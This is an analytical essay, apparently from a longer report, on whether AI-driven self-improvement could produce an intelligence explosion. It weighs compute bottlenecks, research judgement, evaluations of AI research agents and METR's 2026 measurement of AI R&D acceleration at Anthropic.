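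Resistance to improvement is therefore infinite for prior beliefs and becomes infinite as accuracy and speed reach their limits. For data, resistance is unknown because it depends on the system's surroundings. Benthall concludes that a system trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and more informative data. He thinks the chance of an intelligence explosion could be negligible if these became harder to find as the system improved.

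Accuracy and speed do have limits, but Benthall does not estimate how far away they are. Real systems can rarely apply Bayes' rule exactly, because they would have to consider every hypothesis. Even 300 yes-or-no questions have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of answers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Systems therefore have to approximate, and approximations can improve for a long time before they become perfect. Speed has also had a lot of room to improve, as the 700-fold cut in the time needed to match GPT-2 showed. These limits hardly raise resistance until a system gets close to them, when they raise it steeply.

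Benthall's claim about prior beliefs is true by definition, so it rules out little in practice. A system that has examined thousands of coins can learn how common two-headed ones are and start from that figure when it examines the next coin. Benthall would call this an improvement in data, but the system predicts better either way. A system could also build many successors with different starting assumptions and keep the ones that predict best.

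An AI system could also improve by means other than self-modification. It could collect data, or its owners could buy it more chips, and Bostrom's argument allows for both. Benthall accepts this, but he does not show that data and hardware would become harder to get. His argument is good evidence that an isolated system would eventually stall, but much weaker evidence that a system with access to the internet, a laboratory and a budget would.

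His argument about data is stronger, because some facts can only be learned by observation, however long a system thinks. A system that is short of data gets less from each extra hour of thought, so the shortage reduces effective effort. The problem is mild in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often generate its own problems and check its own answers. In AI research, much of the data comes from experiments, which take computing power.

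### Ten times the labour with the same compute

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers, who each design ten experiments a month, and enough compute to run all 100. If it hires 90 more researchers but buys no more compute, it will have 1,000 designs a month and still be able to run only 100. If progress depends only on the number of experiments run, the rate of progress stays the same, and labour and compute are perfect complements. If the new researchers can work out some results without running anything, or choose much better experiments, labour can partly substitute for compute.

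Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher. Inputs are substitutes if the figure is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula for combining them, which gives equal weight to each, is:

*research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

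The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 times as fast | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
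| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tenfold increase in labour brings broadly similar gains in most rows, but the gains from a thousandfold increase differ greatly. When the elasticity is below 1, research speed has a ceiling, however many AI researchers are added. Once research is close to that ceiling, progress slows if each further gain takes more research than the last.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, explains how sceptics at Epoch AI use this formula. They cite an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast. Other estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present speed.

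### Two answers from the same companies

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so estimates from AI companies would be more useful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) for the possibility that compute for experiments is a strong complement to research labour. Whitfill and Wu assembled data on wages, staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers.

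The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour depends on how compute is measured. In the baseline specification, which counts units of compute, the two appear to be strong substitutes. In the other, which counts "frontier experiments" whose cost rises with the size of the most advanced models, they appear to be strong complements. When local wage levels are used to reduce the influence of other factors, the elasticity is about 2.8 in the baseline and 0.1 for frontier experiments. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware looks possible with the first figure and very unlikely with the second.

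The same accounts can support both answers, depending on whether one counts compute or frontier experiments. Suppose wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a laboratory that used to spend equal amounts on the two now spends four times as much on compute as on wages. Compute is then 20 times cheaper relative to a researcher, and the laboratory uses 80 times as much of it per researcher, which gives an elasticity of about 1.5. But if a frontier experiment now takes 100 times as much compute as before, each experiment costs five times as much relative to a researcher. The laboratory runs 20 per cent fewer experiments per researcher, and the elasticity is about 0.14.

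The baseline is therefore the right comparison if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, while the frontier figure is right if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The baseline has the better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not change the result, and it changes it substantially.

Neither estimate is precise, and the study is more useful for identifying the question than for choosing between the answers. The data cover only four companies, with at most 27 yearly observations per sample, and do not distinguish between better and worse researchers. With a different method of calculating compute prices, the baseline elasticity falls to 0.9, just below the threshold. Most of the frontier estimates are slightly below zero, which the theory does not allow, and one is as low as −0.8.

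### Getting more out of fixed compute

Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute could slow research, but describe several ways around this. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. Small experiments may also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could check every experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which usually take less compute than training a new model.

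Davidson's later note also questions the estimates from manufacturing. They often come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas AI labour might grow by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. They also mostly describe the short run, before firms have reorganised to use the extra labour. Factories may take years to do this, but AI systems might reorganise their research in weeks.

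Davidson thinks unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress at least ten times as fast. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. He acknowledges that this relies heavily on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could achieve. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could bring a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute within a year.

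He has a better argument against the frontier specification. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it has not. This is strong evidence that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. But total compute was also growing, so researchers could run more small experiments every year. With fixed hardware, they could run more only by using less compute for each one.

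Ho and Whitfill give the strongest answer to Eth and Davidson in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, because they assume an elasticity of 1, which puts no limit on what extra labour can achieve. They estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of the research input at leading AI companies, based on its share of research spending. Doubling labour alone then multiplies total research input by the cube root of 2, an increase of only 26 per cent. Including compute therefore cuts *r* to about a third of its previous value, which is below 1.

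Their calculation for OpenAI uses continuous yearly growth rates of about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. The compute and staff rates imply that research input grew at about 1.15, which puts *r* just under 1. With compute held fixed, *r* falls to about a third. They warn that such figures leave out research done elsewhere, including in universities. If that research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true return would be higher.

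Davidson would reply that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute, and that better software lets the same compute run more experiments. If every doubling of efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers and twice as many equally useful experiments, both inputs grow together and Ho and Whitfill's penalty disappears. The disagreement is mainly about how much compute a useful experiment needs as AI improves. In Ho and Whitfill's model, with an *r* of 1.5 before the penalty, progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency cuts the compute needed for a useful experiment by about 30 per cent or more. With an *r* of just under 1, even halving that compute would not be enough.

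The available evidence suggests that turning AI labour into progress may be difficult. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research that found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Experiments that use little compute might therefore produce many small improvements but miss the most valuable ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this more directly by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much progress they make.

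Fixed compute mainly lowers effective effort, because each extra AI researcher adds less research than the one before. It may also raise resistance if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries at every scale their compute allows. More chips would ease both problems, so a company that can keep buying them may only be delayed.

### How much research can happen at once

Some experiments cannot start until others have finished. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, though a simple version of Jones's equation implies they could. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. Whether progress still accelerates depends partly on how quickly better technology raises this limit.

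Suppose only 1,000 AI researchers can work productively at the same time, and a company has far more than that. Suppose also that each doubling of software quality takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling also raises the limit to 2,000 researchers, then 4,000, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the limit delays an intelligence explosion but does not prevent it. If each doubling raises the limit by only 20 per cent, every doubling takes 25 per cent longer than the one before, and running more copies of the AI researchers makes no difference.

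### Research judgement and the shadow evaluations

Labour and compute are also of limited use to researchers who choose the wrong experiments. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. The median answer was six times as fast. This is a small group's guess, but it suggests that a system which adds labour without good judgement may achieve much less than the amount of labour would suggest.

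Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents worked on each question without seeing the original paper, and one or more of its authors then reviewed the result.

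The agents in the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, and a separate allowance of computing power for experiments. They could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for comments. The original authors had helped choose budgets that they thought would allow a substantial attempt at the question.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the program that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They found some minor results interesting, but the agents had made little progress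 on the main questions.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Both began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human researchers had tried first, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

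More feedback did not solve the problem. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started over. They also forgot instructions and exceeded the page limit. They left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so more money would probably not have helped much.

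Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent all its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found more realistic data than the first agent did, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. The failures therefore do not seem to be specific to one model or agent program.

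The study covered only two research questions, so it cannot establish how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they published the reviews so that others could check their judgement. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to use newer models in a larger study.

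The study also leaves open how much AI progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. A company might improve its models a great deal through well-defined tasks, such as making training faster, where agents already do well. Poor judgement lowers effective effort on the open-ended work, but if later models acquired better judgement, this would only delay an explosion. The AI reviewers might help models acquire it, since developers could train agents to satisfy a reviewer that reliably recognised good research. But both papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

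*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for how much AI's missing skills limit research output. It treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Unlimited AI labour then makes research output about six times as large if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times as large if it can do 90 per cent. Adding more copies of the AI cannot raise output beyond these limits, but giving it new capabilities can.

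Estimates based on recent AI progress suggest that the ceiling is probably rising fast enough for an explosion, while the supply of AI labour, which also has to grow, is close to the threshold. Both rise fast enough in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations. According to the paper, the model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so 49 per cent is probably too high if those limits are important.

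### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these limits in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development and expects a period of rapid progress. But he thinks an explosion requires a closed loop in which each model brings larger gains than the last and little is lost along the way. He expects friction to increase as companies use more agents and compute, making progress look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

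His first reason is that agents are good at improving one measurable result, while building a leading model means balancing many. A company can lower a model's error on a test without making the model more useful to its customers. He says that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement between 2017 and 2022 about software that would design machine-learning systems automatically, but the software never changed his job. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit this account, though today's agents can do far more of the work than that software could.

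Lambert's second reason is that copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas, and people can supervise only a limited number of copies. A researcher may get a lot from three or four agents, but few people could use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that can only partly be sped up. If a tenth of a project has to happen at its old pace, the project can become at most ten times as fast, however many workers share the rest.

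This limit is severe while people have to assign and check the work. Lambert expects AI managers to soon face it too, but he gives little evidence. AI managers would still have to avoid duplicated work, but they would not have a human's limited attention.

Lambert's third reason is that people will continue to decide who gets expensive computing resources. He says most early improvements by AI cost less than $1 million a day to find, and doubts that companies will hand over billions of dollars of compute for AI systems to use on their own. He calls this friction fairly small. Decisions that take a few weeks each would mainly delay progress, much as retraining does, but if companies refused to provide the compute at all, effective effort would fall.

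Friction does not by itself make growth linear. Suppose that, without friction, each round of self-improvement would make a system 50 per cent better. After ten rounds, it would be about 58 times as good. If friction removes half of every gain, the system improves by 25 per cent a round and becomes about nine times as good, so growth is slower but still exponential. If friction removes half of the first gain, two-thirds of the second, three-quarters of the third and so on, the system becomes only 2.6 times as good, and its percentage growth keeps falling. Lambert's forecast needs losses that grow like this. He gives good reasons to expect some growth in losses, especially from parallel agents, but does not estimate how fast they would grow.

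A reader who responded to an earlier Interconnects post gives a reason to expect faster progress. The reader thinks AI could plausibly automate research engineering within a few years, and that people working without AI might then need only about five more years to build systems that could do all AI research. If automated engineers made progress five times as fast, those five years would become one. The frictions Lambert describes could make the speedup much smaller, but even a doubling would cut the five years to two and a half. The new systems might then supply some of the judgement that Lambert expects to remain scarce.

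## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

If scarce compute, poor judgement and friction cancel out most of the benefit of AI labour, the companies that use the most AI in their own research should be improving their models only slightly faster than before. Outsiders had few ways to check this until METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It draws on far more internal data than AI companies usually share.

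METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of staff and code, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

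### A doubled pace on well-specified tasks

The main measure in the public version is the AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also used the redacted evidence in its overall judgement, which has a wider range. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. At those rates, a year would bring just under 16 months or three years of progress at the old pace.

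Anthropic had published lower estimates. Mowshowitz cites "at least" 1.5 from the system card, the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5, and reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these newer models, which finished training between July and October and remain unreleased. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a sustained speed-up therefore depends heavily on three models that outsiders cannot test.

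Anthropic's public statements about its progress were more cautious than its private ones, though it was preparing to sell shares and might have wanted to exaggerate. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

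The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but a factor of two has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. As Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Anthropic meets when progress is, or soon will be, twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic says only, in its share prospectus, that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning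 threshold.

### Why METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI

Anthropic's training compute has grown every year, including when progress was slower, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

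The 80 per cent figure is the study's most important number for anyone interested in self-improvement, but outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

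Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details behind the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks".

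METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress within 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Some reactions also read too much into the finding, since progress can continue for another year without getting faster. METR does, however, infer a significant risk of further acceleration.

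### Easy-to-check tasks and a slow starting point

METR gives two main reasons why the index may overstate the change. One is that the index mostly tests work that a program or another model can grade. Progress on vaguer tasks, such as choosing a research direction, may have sped up less.

Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and by 19 points in the following year, a 1.9-fold acceleration. If a temporary difficulty had held the company below its normal pace of 13 points a year, the real acceleration would be just under 1.5-fold.

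A change in method can also speed up AI progress without more research labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several growth curves against four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Bostrom's terms, a discovery like this lowers recalcitrance.

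There are also reasons to suspect an error in the opposite direction. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and cases in which the index grew more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Twelvefold productivity in a company that moves twice as fast

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity does not mean an equal gain for the company.

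Earlier research gives reason to doubt such self-reports in general. In METR's first experiment with software developers, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. An update by METR (2026) found that some of the same developers later finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, and that newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the later experiment may have missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. All of these experiments used much weaker models than Anthropic's staff now have, so they cannot refute the twelvefold figure.

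People also mean different things by productivity. Technical workers reported to METR (2026) gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, while their median gain in speed was threefold. Someone who can run three analyses in the time one used to take will probably add two that did not seem worth doing before.

Code shows the same gap between quantity and value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though he warns that some of his METR colleagues disagree. His inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

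By Amdahl's law, even a real twelvefold speedup on some tasks may only double the overall pace of research. Suppose half the time on a research project goes into coding and analysis, and half into waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the whole project becomes 1.85 times as fast. If coding and analysis took no time at all, the project would be twice as fast.

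Companies have also tried to measure AI's share of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If people were doing as much research as before and Claude's 26 per cent came on top, total research would be only 35 per cent larger. For research to double, most of the increase would have to come from AI's help with work that people lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

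OpenAI's evidence is similar. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In his September post, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The shadow evaluations also found AI agents to be strongest on well-defined tasks under human direction.

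### What a doubled pace implies about effort

A doubled pace fits many combinations of effort and resistance in Bostrom's ratio. For example, effort may have doubled while resistance stayed the same, or grown sixfold while resistance tripled. METR's finding about training compute rules out one possible source of extra effort, and its 80 per cent figure is a judgement that AI supplied most of the rest, but neither is an estimate of resistance.

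Cotra estimates how much extra effort the doubled pace would require. AI capability depends on compute and algorithms. If each used to supply half of Anthropic's progress, and compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range for this speed-up is two to three times. Better algorithms in turn need research labour and compute for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, and compute for experiments is also growing as before, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, because progress rises only as the square root of labour. Cotra's range therefore implies four to nine times as much labour.

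She then raises the estimate to about ten, because Anthropic has been using up the easier discoveries faster than before. She calls this very uncertain but notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain employees report. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because her figure is for a researcher who does everything ten times as fast, including reading, talking and thinking, whereas an employee answering a quick poll may have been thinking only of the work done with AI.

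The calculation does bear on the dispute over compute. If labour and compute were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double the pace of algorithmic improvement. With an elasticity of 0.71, tripling the pace would take about 22 times as much labour. If METR is right about the size and cause of the speed-up, the most pessimistic estimates are hard to maintain, unless Anthropic also greatly increased its compute for experiments or learned to run them with less compute.

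### One step up in speed or continuing acceleration

A single improvement in research tools raises the pace of progress only temporarily, because faster progress also makes resistance rise faster. Cotra points out that AI has to add more effort every year to keep the pace at twice its old level, because the human workforce is growing no faster than before. For the loop to accelerate, AI's contribution has to grow much faster still.

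The table below uses made-up numbers to show the difference. Without AI, human research effort doubles every year, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and efficiency doubles once a year. The last column shows the factor by which AI multiplies human effort at the start and after each of the three years.

| Path | Doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | AI's multiplier of human effort |
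|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off improvement in tools | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Lasting step up in speed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Continuing acceleration | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.4, 5.5, 89, 22,700 |

The pace doubles in year 1 on all three paths, so an annual figure like METR's isn't enough to distinguish them. Anthropic could report "two years of progress in one" on any of them, but only the last leads to an explosion.

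By the time the third path needs a multiplier of 22,700, its algorithms would be about 16,000 times as efficient. If the gains applied to running AI systems as well as training them, the same chips could run about 16,000 times as many AI researchers. The path is therefore coherent if AI can do nearly all of the research. If people still have to do a tenth of the research at their old speed, the multiplier cannot exceed ten, and progress will fall behind the third path before the end of year 2.

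Growth can also speed up for several years without any feedback. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic was becoming a bigger part of it. This effect will end once Anthropic makes up nearly all of the total. Research could speed up in the same way if AI accelerates some kinds of work and those kinds gradually come to make up most of a company's effort.

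### Whether an explosion is near

Cotra thinks METR's study is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She says that if more capable models speed up researchers further and the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks the same trend could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of the year.

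The best reason to take these dates seriously is that the result surprised people who had thought hard about diminishing returns. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because it would require an unusually large increase in some input other than compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the measured figure is right, they either underestimated how much effort AI would add or overestimated how quickly resistance would rise. The September calculations of loop strength, which predate METR's study, may need revising for the same reason.

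A sceptic can accept every number METR published and still reject the extrapolation. METR compares one speed before October 2025 with one after, which is enough to show that the pace changed, but showing that it keeps changing requires at least a third. The evidence for a third is the rise in employees' estimates from roughly sixfold to twelvefold, which METR puts little trust in, and the recent increase in some growth rates, about which little is public. The sceptic can also object that the index omits much of the judgement people still supply, and that the measured speed-up comes from one company.

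The stronger sceptical claim, that AI labour barely affects progress, has become harder to defend. Scepticism about what happens next is still reasonable. Extrapolating to superintelligence within a year depends on AI's contribution growing along something like the third path in the table, but a single year of doubled progress is about equally good evidence for the second.

More frequent measurements would help distinguish the three cases. In the example, the one-off improvement brings 1.17 doublings in the first half of year 1 and 0.83 in the second, continuing acceleration brings 0.83 and then 1.17, and a lasting step brings 1 in each half. These differences are small compared with METR's confidence interval, so a clear answer may need another year of data. The gap would be easy to see by then, since year 2 brings 1.3 doublings with the one-off improvement, 2 with the lasting step and 4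 with continuing acceleration.

Anthropic could get evidence sooner by randomly assigning an older model to some research projects and its newest model to others, then comparing the results per month and per unit of compute. Repeating this with each new model would show whether AI's contribution to research effort was levelling off, growing steadily or growing faster each time. Comparing that contribution with the gains in algorithmic efficiency would give an estimate of how quickly resistance to improvement was rising. The experiment would also have to include projects whose results are hard to grade, because an acceleration confined to easily checked work could stall when the remaining problems were hard to check.
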